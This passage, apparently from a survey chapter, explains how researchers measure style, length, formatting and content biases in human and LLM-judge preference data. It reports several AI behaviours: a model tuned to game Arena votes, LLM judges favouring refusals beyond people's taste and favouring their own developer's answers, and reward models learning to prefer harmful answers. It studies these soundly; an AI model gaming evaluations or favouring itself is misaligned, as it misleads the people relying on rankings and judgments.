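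With all the controls in place, Llama 4 Maverick Experimental and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned the Llama model for this kind of vote, and Arena complained that Meta should have been clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Llama model's drop is therefore a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how much tone contributed, because the same correction included length and formatting.

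### What one unit of length is worth

If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, a coefficient of 0.2381 gives the answer that is one unit longer a win probability of

1 / (1 + e^−0.2381) = 0.559

or about 56 per cent instead of 50. The same calculation gives 50.7 per cent for one unit of headers.

How much extra text one unit represents depends on what LMSYS means by "normalize", which its post does not define. The word usually means dividing by the standard deviation, and that reading is more plausible here because LMSYS compares the coefficients with one another and says that this requires proper normalisation. One unit would then be a typical difference in relative length between two answers. If the standard deviation were 0.33, for instance, one unit would mean that one answer was twice as long as the other. Without the division, an answer twice as long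 would win just 52 per cent of the time, and a difference of one whole unit would be impossible in practice, because (A − B) / (A + B) equals 1 only if answer B is empty.

The coefficient of 0.2381 equals 41 points on the chess-style rating scale, slightly more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. It comes from votes cast in early 2025 or earlier and may have changed since, but an effect of that size would be enough to reorder the top of the leaderboard.

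### Current controls at Arena and elsewhere

Chen and colleagues announced that tone control would soon come to every leaderboard category. Arena's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, has no entry for it. Arena, then called LMArena, publicly released ranking code that uses a Bradley–Terry model with extra features for the style-controlled leaderboards. Arena's public dataset has the text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

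The search leaderboard has shown the uncorrected version by default since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style had different effects there. In May 2026, when Arena added its position term for contests that begin in an ordinary chat, it also added a term for models from the same developer as the earlier answers in that chat. Those models had an advantage, which Arena treats as a bias, though a user halfway through a long conversation might have good reason to want the next answer to resemble the previous ones.

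Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), another ranking based on human votes, controls for length, Markdown and loading time. The left-hand answer won 67 per cent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20 per cent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter; the remaining votes included ties. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Answers that took longer to load also did better. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a wait with careful work, or that a variable missing from the regression could explain the result. People generally dislike waiting, so the coefficient for loading time is hard to interpret as a preference for slow loading. The coefficient for length comes from the same regression, so it may not measure a preference for length either.

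### DSArena: figures, pages and tool calls

The answers on these sites are mostly chat messages. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to much longer work. A user of their site uploads a dataset and a question about it, and two LLM agents each write and run code to analyse the data, then produce a report. The average report has 13 pages and takes 12 minutes. The site places the two analyses in random order, hides the models' names and asks the user to choose. Over four months it collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models.

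Sun and colleagues measured nine features of every analysis. For each feature, they took the difference between the two analyses on a logarithmic scale and divided it by its standard deviation. They then fitted a separate regression for each feature and a joint regression with all nine. Every regression included terms for the models and for position. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of winning rise by half for each standard deviation increase in the difference.

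| The analysis with | Share of wins | Odds ratio, feature alone | Odds ratio, all nine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer running time | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| More figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| More tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| More files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| More tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| More LLM turns | 62.4% | 1.51 | 0.99 (0.67–1.48) |
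| More tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 | 0.94 (0.66–1.32) |
| More words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| More pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |

The columns give different results because they hold different things constant. Token use seems irrelevant in the first column, but with terms for the models added, the analysis that used more tokens did better. Presumably some weaker models use many tokens, which hides the association in the raw numbers. Reports with more words won 68.3 per cent of the time, but word count had no clear effect in the joint regression, which in effect compares reports with the same number of figures and tables.

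Figures, tables and running time remained associated with winning in every column. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 63 per cent. The result for files is weak, because its interval only just excludes 1 and it would not remain significant after a correction for testing nine features. All the intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because Sun and colleagues resampled votes as if they were independent, although the average user cast between two and three votes.

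They also had three LLM judges choose between the analyses in 500 of the pairs. The judges were Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, and each agreed with the human vote on 66 or 67 per cent of pairs. The disagreements had a direction:

| How often the evaluator chose the analysis with | Users | Average of the judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
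| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

The gaps for words and tables were under 3 points. In a tool call, the agent runs code or opens a file, so an analysis with many tool calls usually involves more checking. The judges stressed validation and statistical support in their explanations. In one comparison of survival analyses, all three judges preferred the report that handled incomplete follow-up properly, while the user chose the one with the better charts.

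This comparison avoids a problem with the regressions, because users and judges saw the same 500 pairs and any hidden difference in quality between two reports was there for both groups. Random voting by users can't explain the pattern either, because it would pull all their percentages towards 50, and for figures and pages the users are further from 50 than the judges. The two groups therefore weigh something differently, though not necessarily the number of figures, since reports with more figures may also be easier to read.

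Reports with more pages won 50.4 per cent of all 2,038 votes but 68.9 per cent of the human votes in the sample of 500 pairs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Either the sample was not random or the page counts cover different sets of reports. The gaps may be smaller or larger among the other votes. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the 12 competing models, so it sometimes judged its own work.

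Sun and colleagues also report on 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the report that the judges had rated more correct in 15 of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 25 to 29. This shows that the judges gave more weight to their own assessment of correctness than to figures. An independent statistician would have to check the 37 pairs before anyone could say that the users were wrong.

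### Differences in quality that the regression leaves out

In all of these studies, an apparent preference for style could actually be a preference for quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which is both longer and more likely to be right.

This confounding could be large enough to account for everything in Arena's length coefficient. Suppose two models are equally strong overall, and raters pick the better answer 70 per cent of the time without paying any attention to length. Each model writes more when it knows more, so the longer answer is the better one in 65 per cent of pairs. The longer answer then wins

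0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.56

of the time, about the same as Arena's figure for one unit of length.

The model strength terms address part of this problem. If a model is better than its rivals on every question and always writes more, its strength term can account for the wins. The length coefficient comes mainly from whether a model does better than usual against a given rival when its answer is longer than usual. But a model's knowledge also varies from question to question, and no term in Arena's regression captures that. AlpacaEval's instruction effect captures only a little of it, because it assigns each instruction a single difficulty value that all models share.

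A regression can control only for features that someone can measure. The list coefficient fell by 72 per cent when LMSYS added length to its regression. Nobody knows how far the length coefficient would fall if accuracy were added too, because most questions on Arena have no answer key. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

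Running time in *DSArena* is probably another case. It had one of the largest odds ratios, even though users disliked waiting. When they stopped an unfinished analysis after its rival had finished, they did so within ten minutes in 80.6 per cent of cases. Longer runs most likely won votes because they produced more thorough reports. If stopped analyses never reached a vote, slow runs would also look more popular than they are.

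### Does length work by carrying information?

One reply is that judges like long answers for the information in them, so length and quality are not competing explanations. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides perceived quality into two parts. Desirability is what makes an answer trustworthy at any length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the paper measures as conditional entropy, roughly how much the text contains that the question doesn't already determine.

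To separate the effect of length from that of information mass, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo for different kinds of answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and had the same model judge them against its ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times were longer but contained no new information, and they won less than half the time. Wordy answers full of unrelated detail, with entropy close to that of the originals, also won less than half the time. Asking for concise or detailed answers changed information mass along with length. The concise answers won 16 per cent of the time and the detailed ones 66 per cent.

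The repeated answers show that this judge did not reward length alone. They are weaker evidence about ordinary padding, because a text that appears three times in a row looks like a malfunction, while a polite introduction and a closing summary do not. The reply's measure of information is also a problem. In the study, entropy rises steadily with the number of words, and it does not distinguish facts the user needs from facts they don't. In one example, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words to a much shorter one that people preferred. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the user had asked a simple question.

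Hu and colleagues also had people compare the answers, which provides a test of AlpacaEval's length correction:

| Answers | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three rows, the correction moved the judge's verdicts further from people's. People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so there is no sign here that length influenced the judge more than it influenced them. This is compatible with the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena, because Dubois and colleagues ranked 38 different models, some of which may have been tuned to AlpacaEval, while Hu and colleagues varied the instructions to a single model. But if users' taste is the standard, a correction should remove only the part of the judge's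 length effect that exceeds the users' own.

Hu and colleagues prefer to match answers by length before comparing them. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and a chatbot's answer is compared with the reference from its own band. People then preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent against the ordinary baseline, so roughly half of the advantage over 50 per cent remained at similar length. The matching is loose, since answers of 30 and 190 words fall in the same band. Concise answers still won only 29.6 per cent of the human comparisons.

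They used the same bands to examine direct preference optimisation, a way of training a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It made the answers of the largest version of Tülu 2, an open model, about 45 per cent longer. That version's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.3 points overall and by 7.0 points with matched lengths, so most of the gain did not depend on a difference in length from the baseline's answers.

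## Finding unlisted preferences in recorded choices

A regression on recorded verdicts can only test features that someone thought to measure. LMSYS measured length, headers, lists and bold text, and Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji. Neither list includes refusals or mentions of sustainability, but these two features are each associated with large differences in how often an answer wins.

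Any two answers differ in so many ways that measuring every difference wouldn't show which ones affected the choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes and a liberal arts course. But Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and the choice alone gives a statistical model no basis for favouring either explanation. More choices would soon rule out the alphabet. Choices between chatbot answers are harder to explain, because the answers can differ in thousands of ways at once and many of those differences occur together. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the differences to a few dozen features that a person can read.

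### From two answers to a named feature

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven sets of recorded choices for unlisted preferences. They began with each answer's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives 1,536 numbers that describe how the answers differ, but a reader can't interpret any of them.

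The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks. Movva and colleagues trained one for each dataset, with 32 blocks:

embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is one typical way for two answers to differ, which the network learns from the whole dataset. Each z is the amount of that difference in a particular pair. "Sparse" means most z values are zero, and only about four of the 32 were nonzero in an average pair. If d₅ stood for jokes, z₅ would be positive when A jokes more, negative when B does, and zero when neither does.

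At this point the features have no descriptions. For each one, GPT-5 read five pairs with large values of z and described what separated the answers, for example "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, GPT-5 mini then read 300 other pairs and picked the answer in each pair that fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept the description whose results correlated best with z, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not significant.

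A name that fits its feature only loosely can pass this check, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of only about 0.18 is significant. In the Arena data, the feature named "refuses user's request" was active in 16 per cent of pairs, but a model that looked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8 per cent. The feature must also cover something else, perhaps evasive or partial answers. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying pairs and treating the names as a starting point.

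Some better evidence that the features correspond to real reasons comes from Community Alignment, a dataset in which some raters wrote down why they preferred an answer. An LLM judge matched 60 per cent of these explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

The last step is a regression like those on length and tone, run separately for each feature:

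log-odds that A wins = α + β × z + γ × (difference in word count)

The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the difference between A's win rate when A has more of the feature and A's win rate when B has more, at the same difference in length. Because the order of the answers is random, a change of +20 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60 per cent of the time.

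### Measurable and expressed preferences

The autoencoder is not given the votes, so its features show only how the answers in a dataset differ. Movva and colleagues call these features the dataset's measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the features that also predict which answer the raters chose. If both answers about the wasp nest always said to call pest control, the votes could not reveal a preference for caution, however many were collected.

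The preferences a study can find depend on how developers produce the answers, as two of the datasets show. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values. These answers were similar in style but recommended different things, such as concrete steps or a change of mindset. A study of PRISM could therefore miss a preference for concrete steps because its answers rarely differed in that respect. Developers can check for such gaps before they pay raters.

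### Refusals, formatting and sustainability

The table lists some of the expressed preferences. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and the Reddit data compares comments by upvotes.

| Dataset | The answer | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
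| Arena | avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | stresses concrete steps over mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
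| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement over guidance | +10 | 18% |

Arena's voters had a strong content preference against refusals. An answer that refused won only about 35 per cent of the time against one of the same length that didn't. In the pairs with the largest values, the refusing model had usually been right to turn down a toxic request, but the voters chose the other answer. The effect for sexual content was no smaller after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so it was not just a by-product of the preference against refusals.

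The 19 points for formatting are surprisingly large. By LMSYS's coefficients, an answer one unit ahead in headers, lists and bold text together would win 52 per cent of votes at equal length, compared with almost 60 per cent here. The two scales differ, and Movva and colleagues left out questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding. Their regression also has no term for the models that wrote the answers, so differences in the models' strength may account for part of every number in the table, including this one and the 31 points for refusals.

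Community Alignment's raters tended to reject advice about sustainability, probably because it was irrelevant. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A developer who saw only the label "sustainability", though accurate, might conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, even though three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to mark down environmental advice where a user wants it.

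Raters in one dataset sometimes like a feature that raters in another dislike. To compare the datasets, the researchers had GPT-5 mini label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. The groups also asked different questions, so these results need not mean that their tastes differ. A joke that suits a Reddit thread may not suit a conversation about abortion. Either way, developers who mix these datasets to train one reward model give it contradictory examples.

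An average can also hide disagreement within a dataset. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs.

The researchers used the 32 feature values to predict votes and measured the result by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average and a reward model 0.766. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over guessing. The reward models therefore used information that the 32 features do not contain, but even they were far from predicting every vote.

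### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the votes against refusals matter for training. They trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The model chose the right answer to 8.9 per cent of the safety questions. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model had learned to prefer harmful answers. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, and its scores on other subjects, such as maths, did not change significantly.

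The experiment shows that the feature can identify votes that make a reward model unsafe, but it provides little evidence about why people voted as they did. Training on the reversed votes would teach a reward model to favour refusals even if the voters had objected to something other than the refusal itself, such as a lecturing tone.

Reversing votes in this way also changed the leaderboard. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. The new ranking makes sense as a way to rank models that a developer could safely release, but as a measure of what users like, it replaces real votes with invented ones.

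### Comparing three LLM judges with people

The same method works on the verdicts of LLM judges. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in 27,734 pairs that people had already judged, drawn from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained one autoencoder on the combined data and got reliable names for 18 of its 32 features. They calculated the change in win rate for each feature, separately for people and for each judge.

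The judges favoured refusals more than people did. One feature compares answers that fulfil an inappropriate or harmful request with answers that refuse on safety or ethical grounds. The effect of fulfilling the request on the win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. For a related feature about potentially sensitive requests, the effect was about four points lower for Claude than for people, while the other two judges were closer to people. Claude was also the only evaluator to mark down answers that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI.

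All three judges preferred answers about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes to answers about flexibility and uncertainty, while people preferred the reverse. This is the best supported of the differences, because careless voting could weaken people's measured preference but could not reverse it.

The result for empathy is weaker. People and judges both tended to reject answers that framed a situation in terms of growth and resilience when the alternative was about emotions, empathy or spirituality. The effect was at least seven points smaller for people. People may care less about the difference, but noisier votes would also produce this gap.

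Noise may affect the judges as well. Claude chose the second answer in 61 per cent of pairs even though the order was random, so position must have determined some of its verdicts. That would make its preferences for content look weaker than they are.

A content preference can also look like a preference for a particular developer. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the feature for harmful requests was active. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that this probably explains part of the gap.

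They also ran GPT-5.1 on Reddit comments giving legal and academic advice. On legal questions, it was more inclined than Reddit's users to prefer comments that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures over comments that suggested a lawsuit or surveillance equipment. The gap was about 16 points, and it was just as large for detailed advice compared with simply telling someone to call the police. On academic questions, GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal comments, whereas users favoured short, informal ones.

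These results need checking because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's users on only about 30 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected from random choices. GPT-5.1 may have opposite tastes to Reddit's users, who reward jokes and brevity. But an error that swapped the winning and losing comments would also turn an agreement rate of 70 per cent, the rate on the main dataset, into 30 per cent.

### Readable features predict less

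Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of producing 32 features. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data varies most. Two of the methods first train a neural network to predict a judge's verdicts and then extract features from inside the network. The last three columns give the AUC for predicting each judge's verdicts.

| Method | Features with a reliable name | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini |
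|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, most predictive features kept | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Network trained on verdicts, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Network trained on verdicts, sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

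The most readable method's gain over 0.5 was between 35 and 47 per cent of the best method's, depending on the judge. Even that range includes the contribution of the 14 features without a reliable name. A list of named features can therefore look complete but omit most of what drives a judge's verdicts.

One likely reason is that the trained network also receives the question. A refusal is a good answer to a request for bomb instructions but a bad answer to a request for a bread recipe. The autoencoder receives only the differences between the answers, so it can represent both refusals the same way, and the regression then has to give them a single weight.

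### Having a model propose the rules

Another approach skips the embeddings and asks a language model directly what could explain the choices. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles and a model judges answers by them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and try to recover such a list, in five steps:

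1. A model reads a pair of answers, is told which one won, and proposes rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar rules.
3. It picks one rule at random from each group.
4. A model applies every remaining rule to every pair and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The algorithm discards rules that rarely apply or predict badly and ranks the others by correct minus incorrect predictions.

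To test the finished list, the researchers give it to an LLM judge and count how often the judge reproduces the original choices. High agreement alone would prove little, since the judge might have made the same choices without the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the human choices in a dataset from AlpacaEval, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 34 per cent of these reversed choices by default and 61 per cent when given rules extracted from other reversed pairs, so the rules must have carried information about the choices.

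The method does less well when preferences are subtle. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, extracted rules from 1,000 pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, and a judge using them reproduced 60.7 per cent of 500 other choices. A judge with irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 56.6 per cent. The four-point gap could well be due to chance. Henneking and Beger also found that rules proposed from a single pair were often far too specific. One such rule was to prefer the answer that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Writing more general rules and proposing them from groups of similar pairs helped on easier data, but raised the score on these pairs by only 0.1 points.

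Findeis and colleagues also used their method to look for biases. A rule favouring numbered lists picked the winner in 62 per cent of the Arena pairs to which it applied, and in 72 per cent on PRISM. A rule favouring neutrality over information was right 58 per cent of the time on PRISM but only 41 per cent on Arena. The wording of such rules can suggest more than the data supports. When given the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", the model probably just picked the longer response, because it applied the rule to 97 per cent of pairs and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. The rule was right 57 per cent of the time on Arena, but that need not mean a preference for padding.

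Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on five datasets, taking the top ten features or rules from each approach per dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of Movva and colleagues' 50 features significantly predicted the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules. None of the ten rules for Arena mentioned Markdown or unsafe content. Findeis and colleagues did find a preference for numbered lists on Arena when they tested 400 candidate rules, so the rule-based method can detect formatting preferences, but a short list of rules may omit them.

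### Scoring one trait at a time

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) turns the rule-testing step into a toolkit. A model picks the answer in each pair that shows more of a trait, such as confidence, and the toolkit compares these picks with the human choices. It can generate new traits automatically, but the published experiments mostly use a list that the researchers compiled from earlier work and online discussions.

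The toolkit reports a strength for every trait:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait. κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at one half, which equals the trait's win rate minus its loss rate. In 10,000 Arena conversations, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. Conciseness had a strength of −0.09 and refusing to answer −0.05.

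Refusals look unimportant here, with a strength of −0.05, although they had the largest effect of any Arena feature in "What's In My Human Feedback?". The two results are compatible because strength also depends on how common a trait is. Multiplying the change of −0.31 for refusals by their prevalence of 0.16 gives −0.05. The same calculation for formatting gives 0.09, about half of the toolkit's 0.17, probably in large part because the toolkit doesn't hold length fixed. A trait that matters in few conversations will always have a low strength, so the effect within the relevant pairs is more useful to a developer worried about harmful answers.

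The toolkit can also compare kinds of raters. In a dataset where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same conversations, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strengths for formatting followed the same order. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts may have relied on simpler rules of thumb. More random error in the experts' judgments would also lower their figures, but experts seem unlikely to be the more careless group.

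### A list of rules is not a decision procedure

Suppose a list contains two rules: prefer the more detailed answer, and prefer the more direct one. One answer about resetting a router gives only the necessary step, and the other also explains what the reset will erase. The rules favor different answers, and the list doesn't give either rule priority.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original method, measured how much this matters. The team applied the same lists in several ways, either giving the whole list to an LLM judge or counting how many rules favoured each answer. The judge and the count agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5 per cent of the human choices and the count 60.7 per cent. Part of the judge's success may therefore come from its own preferences, which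 it can use wherever the rules are vague or conflict.

Using counterexamples to rewrite weak rules narrowed the gap. The judge and the count then agreed on 78 per cent of pairs, and their accuracy was nearly equal, at 65.5 and 64.6 per cent.

The wording of a rule also leaves room for interpretation. When two different models both considered a rule relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 per cent of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself only 80.5 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement between models is inconsistency that one model also shows on its own.

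A regression on named features avoids the first problem because its weights determine what happens when features conflict, but it still depends on a model to name the features. Clifford and colleagues recommend reporting which models proposed, applied and combined the rules. Equivalent information would be useful for autoencoder features.

### Asking the evaluator

Recorded choices show which features are correlated with winning, but not what the rater had in mind. Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists of rules may explain the same data equally well. An obvious next step is to ask raters why they chose as they did.

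Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. After each choice, participants saw short statements of what a statistical model had inferred about their preferences, for example about the emotional depth of a film. They could accept, remove or change these statements, depending on the version of the experiment. Their corrections improved predictions of their other choices. The experiments did not include chatbot answers, which may be a harder case. Their named dimensions captured 6 per cent of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, films and wines.

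An LLM judge can easily give reasons for every verdict. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, October 2026) uses such reasons as data. The judge compares two texts and names the qualities on which they differ, and a second model groups similar phrases into features. A statistical model then estimates each text's score on every feature, correcting for position bias and for the judge's tendency to mention some qualities more than others.

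The researchers tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once and asked which features distinguished them, found 13. The test is useful because the right answer is known, but it covers only how the letters differ, which corresponds to measurable preferences. The planted features were also nearly independent of one another, which real features rarely are.

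To study what judges reward, Arnaudo and colleagues had four LLMs compare school essays, with 2,000 pairs in each of two collections. Each judge first chose the better essay and then listed the qualities in which the winner was ahead. The statistical model treats the verdict as a sum:

log-odds that the first essay wins = sum of its leads on all features + position bonus

The four judges named many of the same features but gave them different weights. On a collection of persuasive essays, they weighted control of the thesis almost equally and differed most on sentence-level control. An essay one standard deviation ahead on that feature alone would win 69 per cent of the time with one judge and 89 per cent with another.

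These weights are based on reasons the judges gave after they had decided. If a judge responds to something it never mentions, the statistical model attributes the effect to the qualities it does mention. Length may be an example. The judges were prompted not to treat length in itself as a difference in quality, so it could not appear among the features even if longer essays won more often.

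## Rewriting answers to test for style and format preferences

Controlled rewrites can separate the effects of length, layout and quality, which vary together in the answers behind recorded verdicts. Suppose an answer explains in a paragraph how to reset a router. An experimenter puts the same sentences into a numbered list, shows the judge the new version and checks whether the verdict changes. If verdicts change for many answers, mostly in favour of the list, the judge has a presentation preference, provided that the rewrites changed only the layout.

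Researchers rewrite answers to test for style and format preferences in two ways. In a direct contest, the judge compares two versions of one answer side by side and should call a tie, because their content is the same. In a flip test, the judge chooses between two different answers, the experimenter rewrites one of them in a different style or format, and the judge chooses again to see whether the choice changes. Direct contests can reveal weak preferences because the versions differ only in style or format. Flip tests are closer to ordinary judging, where a style or format feature changes the judge's choice only if it outweighs a real difference between the answers.

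### The signed bias score

Soumik used direct contests and summarised the verdicts in a signed bias score:

b = share of verdicts for the version with the feature − share for the version without it

The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count towards neither share. Suppose a judge compares 50 answers in Markdown with the same answers in plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders. Of the 100 verdicts, 80 favour Markdown, 12 favour prose and 8 are ties. The score is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. A judge with 68 verdicts for Markdown and 32 ties would get the same score, even though it never preferred prose.

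A score near zero can mean that the feature doesn't affect the judge's verdicts, or that it helps some answers and hurts others. In Soumik's test, GPT-4o's overall score for Markdown was 0.10, but it was 0.35 on maths questions and −0.45 on creative writing. Scores also vary by chance, and with 50 verdicts and no ties, a score near zero has a margin of error of about 0.28.

### CALM's twelve biases

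*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a collection of tests for twelve suspected biases. Six of the tests swap the order of the answers, pad an answer, give it an emotional tone, add an invented citation, break its reasoning, or add an irrelevant detail about what one of the assistants likes to eat. Three attach a label, such as a famous model's name or a claim that most people prefer one answer. The other three concern the judge's own behavior, for example whether it scores its own answers higher.

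For the tests of padding and tone, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two answers to each of several hundred maths and science questions. Both answers reached the correct result, but one was clear and the other muddled. After the judge compared them, a language model rewrote one under instructions to keep the meaning, and the judge compared the pair again. The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewrite. Ye and colleagues also sent the judge the unchanged pair a second time, and the consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same on that repeat.

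The six judges tested with CALM, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, kept 88 to 98 per cent of their verdicts after padding and 65 to 80 per cent after a change of tone. They kept at least 97 per cent when they judged the same answers again unchanged, so chance explains little of the effect of tone. This robustness rate is less informative on CALM's other main set of questions, which comes from preference data and has less stable verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6 per cent of its verdicts there after an invented citation was added, but it kept only 85.6 per cent when nothing changed, so the first figure is little evidence of bias.

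CALM also pads only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding will stay with the better answer, so the test counts that judge as robust.

### The October 2026 rerun

Lukassen and colleagues addressed both problems when they reran nine of the twelve tests on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. They left out the three tests about the judge's own conduct because typed decision models write no text. They measured the excess, CR − RR, which is the share of verdicts that a change reverses beyond those that reverse by chance. They also tested padding and citations on the better answer and added a control test, bringing the total back to twelve. They generated new citations because most of those in CALM's published file belonged to other questions.

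The table shows how often judges picked the better answer. The figures for the five LLM judges of 2026 and the typed decision models are medians.

| Change | Judge | No change | Worse answer changed | Better answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | 2026 LLM judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
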